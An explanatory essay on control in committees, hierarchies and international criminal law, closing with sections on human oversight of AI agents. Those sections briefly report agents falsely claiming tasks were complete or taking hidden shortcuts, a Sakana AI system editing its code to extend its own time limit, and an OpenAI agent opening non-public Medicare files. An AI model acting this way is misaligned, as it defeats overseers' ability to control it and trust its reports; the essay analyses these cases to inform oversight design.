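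*Tie-Breaking Power in Committees* (Wagner and Granic, 2017), an earlier paper on the same game, attributes the chair's advantage largely to the other players' limited strategic sophistication. The later experiments suggest that respect for the chair also matters. Some chairs had earned the position by doing well at a word-coding task, while others got it by chance. In the first round, players in Colin's position were 36 percentage points more likely to vote with a chair who had earned the role, but by the fourth round there was no difference. Calling the tie-breaker "chair" rather than just another voter had no effect.

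Granic and Wagner measure the chair's "real power" by how often her favourite option wins, which was 56 percent of the time. This is her success rate for one set of preferences, and most of her successes depended on someone else voting against his own interests. The figure overstates her control, because she will lose that control if he realises his mistake.

### Votes that can change the result

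Having more votes doesn't always give someone more control. Suppose a company has three shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. One can measure their power by listing every combination of supporters and checking who could turn a win into a defeat by leaving.

| Supporters | Votes | Does the proposal pass? | Who could defeat it by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Yes | Either of them |
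| 50 and 1 | 51 | Yes | Either of them |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Yes | Only the 50 |
| 49 and 1 | 50 | No | – |

None of the three shareholders can pass a motion alone. The largest shareholder is critical in three combinations, and each of the others is critical in one. So the shareholder with 49 votes has the same voting power as the shareholder with 1. Either of them can help the largest shareholder pass a motion, but together they can't pass one without him.

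The Penrose–Banzhaf index, which the economist Stefan Napel describes in *Voting Power* (2017), is each voter's count divided by the number of ways the other voters could vote, which is four here. The shareholders therefore score 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The score is the probability that a voter's choice decides the result if the others vote by tossing coins. In Napel's example, three voters have 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and need a simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so they have equal power and each scores 1/2.

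The scores add up to 1.25 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. The totals exceed one because more than one voter can be decisive at once, like the two people with keys to a safe. Scores on another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, always add up to one. Voters are imagined joining in support of a proposal one by one, and each voter's score is the share of possible orders in which their support makes it pass. The shareholder with 50 votes is decisive in four of the six orders, and the other two shareholders are decisive in one each. This index therefore also gives the shareholders with 49 votes and 1 vote equal scores.

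Being on the winning side of a vote is different from having power over the result. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the shareholder with 49 votes will be on the winning side 62.5 percent of the time, but someone whose vote never counted would still be on the winning side half the time.

The index is based only on the rules. Napel says that friendships, shared interests and skill at argument may matter more in an actual vote. Suppose the shareholder with 1 vote is the sister of the shareholder with 49, and always votes as he tells her. He then controls 50 votes, so nothing can pass without him, and he has as much power as the largest shareholder. Controlling the smallest shareholder doubles his score from 1/4 to 1/2.

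Even then, he can only block proposals. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are in a similar position. Any of them can veto a resolution, but passing one takes nine of the fifteen votes, so a permanent member that wants a resolution needs eight other supporters and no veto from the other four permanent members.

Being indispensable can also be a burden. *The flip side of power* looks at projects that go ahead only if enough people contribute. Some people are indispensable, like a member with a veto, while others contribute more effectively than most, like a chair who can break ties. Unless nobody contributes, the indispensable people tend to do worse than the others. If a village can't build a well without its only mason, the other villagers can leave some of the work to their neighbours, but the mason can't.

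### Replaceable subordinates

In a hierarchy, the leader has the most control over the result when nobody below her is indispensable. Suppose a commander wants a bridge blown up and has five soldiers who know how to do it. Each would obey with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the first refuses, she asks the second, and so on.

| Soldiers she can ask | Probability that someone obeys |
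|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

She fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. On average she needs to ask fewer than two of them. She could also keep the bridge standing by giving no order, assuming no soldier would destroy it without one. So she has nearly assured control over the bridge but only partial control over each soldier.

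The commander's 0.99 chance of success depends on the soldiers deciding independently. If something about the order makes them all obey on six days in ten and all refuse on the other four, each still obeys with probability 0.6, but asking five is no better than asking one. Refusal can also spread, as it did among Milgram's participants. If two refusals lowered the remaining soldiers' chances of obeying to one in ten as well, the commander's chance of success would fall to 0.88. She therefore has a reason to ask each soldier in private.

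In *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups*, Himmelreich (2023) says that organisations often build in replacements at almost every level. The paper begins with Chris Gueffroy, a twenty-year-old who tried to cross the Berlin Wall in February 1989 after hearing a false rumour that the border guards no longer had orders to shoot. Gueffroy was the last person they shot there.

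Himmelreich then imagines a commander who orders soldiers at several stations to shoot an innocent person. The first soldier the victim passes obeys, but if he had refused, another would have shot the victim instead. The victim's death therefore doesn't depend on what any one soldier does. Nor does it depend on the commander, if her superiors could have replaced her. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody is responsible, and Himmelreich argues that the difference each person makes can explain their responsibility. For example, a soldier can control whether he shoots, even if he can't control whether the victim dies.

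Responsibility can also increase towards the top. The Jerusalem court that sentenced Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, held that responsibility generally rises with distance from the man who does the killing. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's explanation is that the leader intends the whole crime, whereas a subordinate intends only his part in it. Another possible explanation is that the leader is harder to replace, and so has more control over whether the crime happens at all.

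### Roxin and control through an organisation

In 1963 the German legal scholar Claus Roxin built a doctrine on replaceability. Lawyers already accepted that someone could commit a crime through an unwitting tool, such as the nurse with the poisoned syringe. But the rule about intervening voluntary acts seems to prevent the first person from counting as the perpetrator when the second acts freely. Roxin argued that a leader can still be a perpetrator, and not just an accomplice, if he commits the crime through an organisation that will replace anyone who refuses. His model was Eichmann, and on his account an official at a desk doesn't need to trick or threaten the killers, or even know who they are.

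In 1994, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this idea to three members of East Germany's leadership over killings at the border. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also allows for it, since it covers crimes that someone commits through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". In a 2008 decision on two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, the court's pre-trial judges set out three conditions:

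- The accused had control over the organisation.
- The organisation was a hierarchical apparatus of power.
- Its members complied with orders almost automatically.

The third condition can be met even if each soldier is quite likely to refuse an order, because the leader can still be almost sure that someone will carry it out, as the example of the bridge shows. The judges also recognised another method, making soldiers obedient through harsh and violent training. This gives the leader more control over each soldier, whereas having replacements leaves each one as free as before.

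### Joint control

Leaders often plan a crime together that none of them could carry out alone. The ICC treats such cases as joint control, an approach it adopted in 2007 in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. Each member of a common plan has an essential task. No one controls the whole crime, but they share control because each could frustrate it by not doing his part.

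Joint control, as with the safe with two keys, gives each member a veto, which is the opposite of being replaceable. If five people are each essential to a plan and each does his part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Five replaceable people who are much less reliable will succeed 99 percent of the time. Each member of the joint plan can stop the crime whenever he likes, but he needs everyone else to bring it about.

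The judges combined the two doctrines in the case against Katanga and Ngudjolo. According to International Justice Monitor's *Appeals Chamber Confirms Decision on Potential Changes to Katanga Case* (2013), the prosecutor accused each of them of using his own militia to commit crimes during an attack on the village of Bogoro. Under the combined theory, which lawyers call indirect co-perpetration, each leader controls his own soldiers through an organisation and shares control of the attack with the other leader.

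The prosecutor made the same accusation against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, over killings in his campaign against drugs. MindaNews' *ICC pre-trial judges confirm charges vs Duterte* (2026) reports that the judges found substantial grounds to believe that he was an indirect co-perpetrator, or had ordered, induced or aided the crimes. Khaleej Times' *ICC confirms charges against Philippine ex-president Duterte for crimes against humanity* (2026) quotes their finding that a network of killers "enabled him to exercise control over the charged crimes together with his co-perpetrators". The judges also pointed to money and promotions for police officers and hit men who killed suspects.

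These findings were enough to send Duterte to trial but don't establish his guilt. His lawyer says the case rests on the uncorroborated word of self-confessed murderers. The trial began on 30 November 2026, and *ICC deputy prosecutor* (Gavilan, 2026) reports the prosecution's claim that he was central to the killings. The alternative charges matter to the question of control because someone can induce a killing without being able to direct or prevent it.

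### Objections to Roxin's doctrine

One complaint is that the doctrine fits bureaucracies better than militias. Roxin had in mind a state with many officials and fixed procedures, while a rebel commander may have a few hundred fighters who follow him out of loyalty, or leave when the money runs out. Katanga's case supports the complaint, because his trial judges decided that the evidence hadn't shown that he controlled an organisation of the required kind, and in 2014 they convicted him as an accessory instead. (They had already acquitted Ngudjolo.) This limits the doctrine's use but doesn't refute it, since it was never meant to cover every armed group.

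Other critics, according to the chapter *Co-Perpetration*, see the court's use of Roxin's theory as a sign that German law has too much influence at the court. *Co-Perpetration* rejects this criticism. Even if the critics are right about the influence, a theory's origin doesn't show whether it describes control correctly.

Some of the court's judges have had doubts about the theory. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert's opinion in the ICC case against Ngudjolo records that pre-trial judges had used the control theory consistently since the Lubanga case, but that Judge Adrian Fulford distanced himself from it at Lubanga's trial. Fulford thought that the statute didn't require an essential contribution, and that requiring one forced judges to guess what would have happened without the accused. Van den Wyngaert also thought that talk of controlling an organisation obscured the relationship between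 the leader and the person who commits the crime.

Fulford raises a serious practical problem, because nobody can observe how a massacre would have gone without one of its leaders. But the same problem arises for any claim about control, including the claim that a dispatcher controls a van. In ordinary negligence cases, courts also guess what would have happened if the defendant had been careful.

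Van den Wyngaert's point concerns what the leader controls. In the bridge example, the commander controls whether the bridge is destroyed but not whether any particular soldier destroys it. Replaceability isn't enough if committing a crime "through another person" means controlling that person's act, but it may be enough if the phrase means controlling whether the crime happens, in which case the individual soldier hardly matters. *Indirect Perpetration Theory* (2015) defends the doctrine as an accurate description of leaders who control the actions of fully responsible subordinates. More accurately, such leaders control what the subordinates do as a group.

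The combined theory is harder to defend. *Indirect co-perpetration* describes how the court joined the two kinds of control, and the article's title raises the possibility that the idea is an "excessive amplification of individual liability". Suppose two leaders each bring a militia to an attack, and the second leader's soldiers murder prisoners. The first leader could have prevented the attack by keeping his militia at home. But he can't give orders to the second leader's soldiers, so once the attack has begun he may have no control over whether they kill anyone. If he planned the murders, he may deserve as much blame as his partner, but that would be because of what he intended and helped to cause.

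### Crozier's maintenance workers

Subordinates who can't easily be replaced can control things that their superiors don't. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described such a group in the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly. Rules settled almost everything in these factories, from pay and promotion to who worked on which machine. The main thing they couldn't settle was when a machine would break down and how long the repair would take.

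Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. The production workers depended on them because a stoppage disrupted their work and could cost them pay. The supervisors were in charge of the workshop, but they didn't understand the machines well enough to tell whether a repair really needed a whole afternoon. To keep this knowledge to themselves, the maintenance workers passed their skills on by word of mouth, got rid of written instructions and discouraged the machine operators from making even small repairs.

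So the maintenance workers could decide which machine to repair first and how long its operator would wait. They had no right to direct the production workers, and nobody would have held them responsible for the factory's output. Crozier concluded that people gain power in an organisation by controlling a source of uncertainty that matters to others.

The maintenance workers couldn't choose what the factory made or how much it paid, and they could do little to an operator whose machine never broke down. A good manual or a few trained supervisors would have ended their control. Crozier saw that experts generally face this problem, because once they have reduced their work to rules, other people can do it without them. The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model similarly has real authority because he knows which site is best, but the maintenance workers got theirs by making sure that nobody else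 knew how to fix the machines.

### Tannenbaum's surveys

The supervisors did not necessarily lose whatever control the maintenance workers gained. The American psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum tested whether one group's gain in control must be another's loss by surveying people in unions, factories, insurance agencies and voluntary associations, and collected the results in *Control in Organizations* (1968). He asked members how much say or influence each level of their organisation had over what happened there, on a five-point scale from little or none to a very great deal.

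Tannenbaum plotted the average answers on what he called a control graph, with the levels of the organisation along the bottom and the amount of control up the side. The slope of the line shows how control is distributed, and its average height shows how much there is in total. Suppose two factories get these scores:

| | Managers | Supervisors | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
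| Second factory | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The workers in the second factory have more control than those in the first, but the managers have no less. Tannenbaum found such differences in real organisations and concluded that the total amount of control isn't fixed. Organisations with a higher total were often more effective. Workers commonly wanted more control for themselves without wanting their managers to have much less.

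Workers who have a say in a plan may be more willing to carry it out, which gives managers more control over what the workers do. In a badly run factory, everyone may have little control, because orders get lost and nobody can predict what the others will do.

Tannenbaum asked about say or influence in his surveys, but the answers record only what people believed. Someone who likes her job may give every level a high score, and an organisation's success may make its members feel influential, rather than their influence making it successful. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point on the scale means the same for a manager as for a cleaner.

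Whether the total is fixed also depends on what one counts. In the chair's game, exactly one player's favourite wins each vote, so if the chair wins more often, the others must win less. A factory is quite different, because its managers and workers often want the same thing, such as machines that run. When they want opposite things, as they may over wages, a gain for one may well be a loss for the other.

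### Whether the group itself has control

A group may also do something that none of its members wants. In an example from Philip Pettit, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do this only if there is a serious danger, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Buy the device? |
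|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on buying the device, they unanimously reject it. If they vote on the three questions and act on the answers, they buy it. So if the group makes its decisions follow from its stated reasons, it will reach a conclusion that every member rejects.

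This doesn't yet show that the members lack control. Each majority is two to one, so any of the three could stop the purchase by changing one "yes" to a "no". They get a result they don't want because they answer honestly.

Christian List and Pettit make the stronger claim in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can control whether something happens while its members control their own parts in it. They compare this to water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the flask by hitting a weak spot in the glass, but the boiling made it almost inevitable that some molecule would. Similarly, a group's procedures may make it almost certain that some member will do a job, while the member who does it controls whether she is the one who does it. List and Pettit hold that both the group and the member can be responsible.

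The bridge example has this structure too, but there the commander makes it likely that somebody will act. One could suspect that whenever a group seems to control something, a person like her is really in control. *How to be minimalist about shared agency* (Salomone-Sehr, 2023) describes a ballet company with an authoritarian choreographer. Each dancer intends only to perform her own part, and some would be happy to have the stage to themselves. They still dance together, because they all follow one plan. The choreographer intends the whole ballet to happen, so there is no need to say that the company does too.

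This works only for groups that have a choreographer. *Joint Guidance* considers two climbers who plan to lean back from a cliff on the count of three and descend together. Both faint at "three", slump into the right position and descend as planned. Neither the climbers individually nor the pair controlled the descent. On this account, joint control requires that people keep each other's tasks in mind, feel committed to one another and adjust as they go. Joint control is more than the sum of what each person controls alone, but it doesn't require a group mind.

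List and Pettit don't think a group has a mind separate from its members' minds either. They think it can have aims and judgments of its own because of how its members are organised. Their disagreement with the view in *Joint Guidance* is partly about whether to call the organised members a single agent, which makes no difference to the range of results the members can bring about together.

Suppose twenty volunteers run a lifeboat station without a leader. They decide by majority vote, and when a call comes in, an automatic system rings them one by one until it finds a crew of four. Any one volunteer can stay at home without affecting whether the boat goes out. If they vote to cover the next bay as well, the boat will start going there, though no single volunteer can send it.

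## What this means for human oversight of automated systems

At the lifeboat station, an automatic system chooses only which volunteer to ring next. It doesn't share control of the boat, because it only works through a list of names. Other systems choose many more of their own steps. Software companies call a program an "AI agent" if it takes a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Human oversight covers the arrangements people use to direct, watch, stop or correct such a system in use.

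### What carries over

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its driver with software that picks the route and steers the van. The argument that control over another's action is always shared assumes that an agent controls his own voluntary actions. If the software doesn't act voluntarily, that assumption doesn't apply to it, and the argument no longer rules out the dispatcher having sole control of the van. The dilemma about assured control doesn't arise either, because no voluntary action is lost when she overrides the software.

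Her control can still be partial, for example if she enters "bridge" and the software takes the tunnel three times in ten because it predicts less traffic there. If a human driver did this, one could say he had the control she lacked. When software does it, perhaps nobody has that control, just as nobody gained the control Natalie lost to the storm.

She may also share control with other people. The company that built the software can change how it weighs traffic against distance, and the firm's owner can change the settings. So she can lack sole control whether or not software acts voluntarily.

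Being in charge involves giving instructions and answering for them, and only the first could pass to software. Software can direct a fleet of vans, but it can't answer for its instructions the way a person can, because it has no wages or job to lose. When a firm replaces a driver with software, someone else has to take over the driver's responsibility for wrong turns, or nobody will be responsible for them.

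### An agent that shares control, or a means of control

Wood (2026), writing mainly about autonomous weapons, assumes that such systems execute processes and are not agents. On his view, someone who uses them properly extends his own will through them. Wood sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and although it then switches the heating on and off without him, the temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a thermostat that has learned to estimate how warm he feels. One day it cools the office because he is wearing a thick sweater, but a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is visiting. Wood says that he still had control of the thermostat, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning, and that he merely forgot about his colleague.

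On this view, people can control a system by setting limits before they start it. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or tractors. Its users can keep it away from building sites, send it into farmland only at night, and program it to switch itself off after an hour.

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, argues that agency is distributed between the person and the machine. One of his cases is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact but classified her in several ways, and its designers had set it to suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened. The driver wasn't paying enough attention. Parks thinks it is a mistake to look for a single component that made the choice.

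Parks also compares AI to a prosthetic limb, which is valuable because it restores agency to its wearer, "not because it can walk away on its own". This is consistent with the claim that agency is distributed, because the comparison is about what AI ought to be. Parks can hold both that machines have taken over some of the agency and that designers should give it back.

We can explain the crash without treating the software as an agent. The engineers decided that the car wouldn't brake hard by itself, and the driver could have braked. Counting the software as a third agent doesn't reveal anything else that anyone could have changed. Shepherd's account also allows a thing to have control without being an agent, so we can say the software controlled the car's speed without giving it a share of the blame.

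But Wood overstates how much control the user has. He says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where each bullet lands. Such a person controls an action but not its result. Similarly, someone who can set the thermostat only in the morning controls the setting but not whether the room will suit an unexpected visitor at three. That person may be responsible if the visitor falls ill, but is in the position of Dennett's gunner rather than the drone pilot.

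### Acting at once, taking turns and supervising

Engineers use "shared control" more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean that a person and a machine act on the same thing at the same time, as when a driver steers while a lane-keeping system nudges the wheel. In traded control, they take turns. For example, a van might drive itself along the motorway and hand over to a person at the exit. In shared control the person and the machine can work against each other, while the danger in traded control is that the person takes over without knowing what is going on.

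*Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (Mandischer, Usai et al., 2024) proposes a way for a person and a robot to divide a task. One leads, and the other fills the gap between what the task requires and what the team can do. Suppose lifting a crate requires a strength of 5, and the person has 3 and the robot 4. Strengths add up, so the robot only has to supply 2. Other abilities, such as eyesight, don't add up, so a team with 3 and 4 can only reach 4 and can't read a faded label that requires 5. The method divides work by ability and doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

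The American engineer Thomas Sheridan described a third arrangement, in which the person supervises a machine that does the work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out the five functions he gave the supervisor:

- Plan what the machine will do and how.
- Teach it the plan.
- Monitor it while it works.
- Intervene if something goes wrong.
- Learn from the result what to do better next time.

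The dispatcher of a self-driving van would choose the day's deliveries, enter them, watch the van on a map, take over if it stopped in the tunnel, and perhaps avoid the tunnel the next day. Monitoring is the hardest of these tasks to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to unusual behavior. It can also defeat the purpose of automation, since a dispatcher who has to watch every turn saves the firm little or no labor compared with a driver. Baum and colleagues conclude that most of the supervisor's useful work has to happen before the machine starts and after it finishes.

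### An experiment with a teammate called Alice

People also seem to behave differently when they think a teammate is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One person steered left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed, each with only a partial view.

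Ten of the teams had three people new to the task. In twelve others, two newcomers flew with "Alice", who controlled the speed. The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI system, but Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and used a voice changer.

Each team flew three sessions and could pass through up to 2,025 rings. The all-human teams passed through more rings (*F*(1, 20) = 23.3, *P* = 0.0001). This *F* implies that the kind of team accounts for about 54 percent of the variation in scores, though small samples tend to exaggerate such figures. The two kinds of team did about equally well on the largest rings. The all-human teams did better on the medium and small ones, but the evidence for those differences is weaker (*P* = 0.027 and 0.049).

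The people who flew with Alice pressed their controls much more often than their counterparts in the all-human teams (*F* = 44.3 for left and right, 36.4 for up and down), and they talked less. Alice pressed her controls about as often as the human speed pilots did. Her teammates came to trust her more from one session to the next, but their teams didn't catch up with the all-human teams.

Qin and colleagues suggest that people overcompensated for faults they thought they saw in Alice, and that this disrupted the team's coordination. Poor coordination could also have caused the extra corrections, since a spacecraft that is badly lined up with a ring needs more of them. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, so other differences between the phases could have affected the scores. Because Alice was a person, the results are about how people act when they believe they are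 working with AI, not how well any AI system flies.

Whichever explanation is right, the number of inputs is a poor measure of control. The records would show Alice's teammates as the busier pilots, although their teams passed through fewer rings. An auditor who measured human oversight by how often people pressed "approve" or grabbed the wheel could make the same mistake.

### Tracking and tracing

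Many people who worry about automated systems ask for "meaningful human control". According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, building on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if the reasons were different, the behaviour would be too.
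- Tracing: at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to answer for it.

A system can track some reasons and miss others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to an action, such as the reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan for the whole journey. A self-driving car could brake, merge and give way perfectly and still fail to track its owner's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly.

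Tracking is similar to the requirement that a controller who wanted something else would have got something else, but a system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track reasons that actually count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the user. Meaningful human control can therefore require that a particular person have less control. If the dispatcher wants the van to speed past a school and the software keeps it at the limit, the van tracks a good reason, but she has less control over it than she would if it did what she wanted.

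Tracing is closer to being in charge, but it also requires understanding. A manager can be in charge of a system she doesn't understand, but then she can't be the person who satisfies the tracing condition. Tracing also doesn't guarantee tracking. A van with failed brakes won't stop even if a mechanic understands perfectly why they failed.

### Disagreement about what the phrase demands

Wood complains that campaigners often don't specify what they mean by meaningful human control. If it means that a person must direct each individual attack, the demand amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, including anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades and that often work without anyone's approval. If choosing the time, place and kind of target is enough, many autonomous weapons could meet it. Two governments could therefore endorse the phrase and disagree about almost every weapon.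 He reports that participants in the United Nations talks on these weapons now use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which seems no more definite.

Wood wants to keep the phrase. He also thinks tracking is too strict a condition, since people control ordinary thermostats even though thermostats can't respond to moral reasons. A defender could reply that a thermostat needs to track very little because it can do so little harm.

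The ambiguity extends beyond weapons. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two new Reddit communities, one for people who run an agent called OpenClaw and one about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The study uses 865 posts and 1,868 comments, nearly all from the communities' first eight days. In the OpenClaw community, "human control" was mostly about permissions, spending limits and undoing mistakes, while in the Moltbook community it was about trust and who is responsible for what an agent posts.

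The statistics are better evidence that the two groups discuss different subjects than that they mean different things by "control". A computer model sorted the discussions into three broad topics, and one analyst matched the topics to themes. The model put 79 percent of the Moltbook discussions under reliability and the risk of failure, which isn't obviously about trust. The claim about meaning rests more on reading what the groups wrote.

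### Fixing the rules before an agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose a form of oversight for systems that act too often for anyone to check each step. Their example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, turning down unimportant requests and passing other matters to her.

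Suppose an automated system handles 48 cases an hour, and the person overseeing it needs 90 seconds to check each one. She would need 72 minutes to check each hour of its work. After an eight-hour day spent only on checking, she would be 96 minutes behind. Even at 45 seconds per case, checking would take more than half her time.

Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time could also miss the most serious failures. An academic's agent may have a good reason for each meeting it turns down, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, however, most of the refusals might go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The academic might approve every refusal and still be appalled by the pattern, because supervising students is part of her job. Similarly, she might not mind if the agent sent an unpublished manuscript to one colleague, but she would mind if it did so half a dozen times.

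So before the agent starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which in her case might be:

- Purposes: keep her mornings free for research, and find time for every student.
- Boundaries: the agent may turn down journalists but may not send out unpublished work.
- Considerations for cases that no rule settles: students matter more than publicity.
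- Escalation conditions: the agent hands a matter to her if it is uncertain, if the request is of a new kind, or if refusals to one group are mounting up.

Afterwards she reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. If five of the 48 items in an hour meet an escalation condition, checking them takes her seven and a half minutes.

An agenda is an attempt to solve the problem Maya had when Tom hung up, since it has to guide the agent while nobody is talking to it. A human assistant would pick up many of her priorities from working in the department, and she could ask him whether he understood why students mattered. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with software, so she has to write her reasons down. They don't expect her to think of everything, which is why she keeps revising.

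If the agenda works, she has a fair amount of control. She can favour students this month and collaborators the next, and the agent's behaviour will change accordingly. But apart from the matters that reach her, she gets feedback only when she reads the records, so a bad pattern can last from one reading to the next.

### Who answers when the rules fail

The research lead must answer for harm of a kind that her role requires her to prevent, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. Answering means explaining and justifying what she did, which isn't the same as accepting blame. She may be able to show that the agenda was a good one, or that she couldn't reasonably have known what it lacked.

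The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view. He holds that a person has to answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, which she lacks if the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. This seems right, though incomplete. A student who lost her supervisor's attention can reasonably ask what the supervisor did to prevent it, even if it turns out that the supervisor did everything they could.

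She may also be to blame if she wrote the agenda carelessly or never read the records. If the agenda was good and the software didn't follow it, the provider, the company that developed the software, is answerable for the harm. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, much as Stringer and Omar could both be fully to blame for one killing.

One of four difficulties Baum and colleagues consider with their proposal is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, satisfying a regulator without affecting what the agent does. They reply that this is easier to spot if the agenda has to give reasons and the inspections have to cover whole patterns of behaviour, but they admit that these requirements don't prevent it. Their definition of tracking suggests a more direct test. The research lead could change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.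 If she tells it to put students first and it turns down as many of them as before, she doesn't have control over whom it turns down.

Another difficulty is luck, since two equally careful people could write similar agendas and only one agenda might cover the case that arises. The reply is that both people must answer for what happens, and luck affects only whether the answer is a justification, an excuse or neither. That removes some of the unfairness, though the unlucky person still has more to explain.

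The proposal also takes a lot of work. She needs time and good tools to inspect the records, and the students need a recognised way to complain. Baum and colleagues accept that an unsupported person would fail at this even if the software were sound. They also limit their account to a single person overseeing one or more agents. This is a large restriction, because in many organisations several people give a system instructions that may conflict.

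Current software may also be unable to follow an agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a study that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including reporting that a task was complete when it wasn't. They conclude that people should wait to use high-risk agents that can't yet meet their requirements.

### What happened in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing AI agents. The team gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot. They examined the results and records afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, but a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

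Passi and Singh explain this by what people delegate. Unlike someone relying on a seatbelt, who delegates only an action, someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates the judgment about how to reach it. The agent's plan can therefore depart from the goal, and its actions from the plan. In science, a correct-looking result is of little use if nobody can say how the agent reached it.

On one account, effective oversight has four requirements. The user must know what the system can do, be able to see what it is doing, have some control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button alone meets none of these, because the user has to know when to press it. In 2025, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it. But someone who can only refuse or interrupt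 has a veto, which is partial control.

People can oversee an agent by steering it before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. Each method has limits, and one of Passi and Singh's examples shows a limit of steering. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments by itself, within a time limit set by the testers. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A rule fixed in advance gives little control if the system can rewrite it, so the limit has to be somewhere the system can't change it. Baum and colleagues similarly include barriers outside the agent among the ways of enforcing an agenda.

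According to Passi and Singh, an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop looking for mistakes. They also warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. They want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority. The people in this laboratory were looking for failures, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

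### Who is in charge of the system

The five questions about being in charge get different answers for the research lead's agent, for European law and for a recent incident.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation or person using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

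These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An assistant that sorts a researcher's messages may not count as high-risk.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of it in August.

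| | Research lead's agent | Article 14 | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right to decide? | The research lead | The overseer, who may reject an output | Whoever runs Medicare, as to who may see the files |
| Whose choice takes effect? | Usually the agent's, within her rules | The system's, unless the overseer overrides it | The agent's |
| Who does the work? | The agent | The system | The agent |
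| Who can stop it? | The research lead, if she knows | The overseer | OpenAI, if it had known |
| Who must answer? | The research lead, and the provider if the software ignores her rules | The provider for the design, the deployer for appointing the overseer | OpenAI, at least as the agent's builder |

("Choice" here means whatever option the system selects, whether or not it selects it voluntarily.)

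Article 14 is mostly about who can stop the system. An overseer could have every ability the article lists and still approve every output, like the uninformed owner in Aghion and Tirole's model. She would then have formal authority, but the system's selections would take effect.

The Act also leaves some doubt about who is responsible. Under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues think it is an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, a deployer who took care to write an agenda might take on more legal duties than one who kept the default settings.

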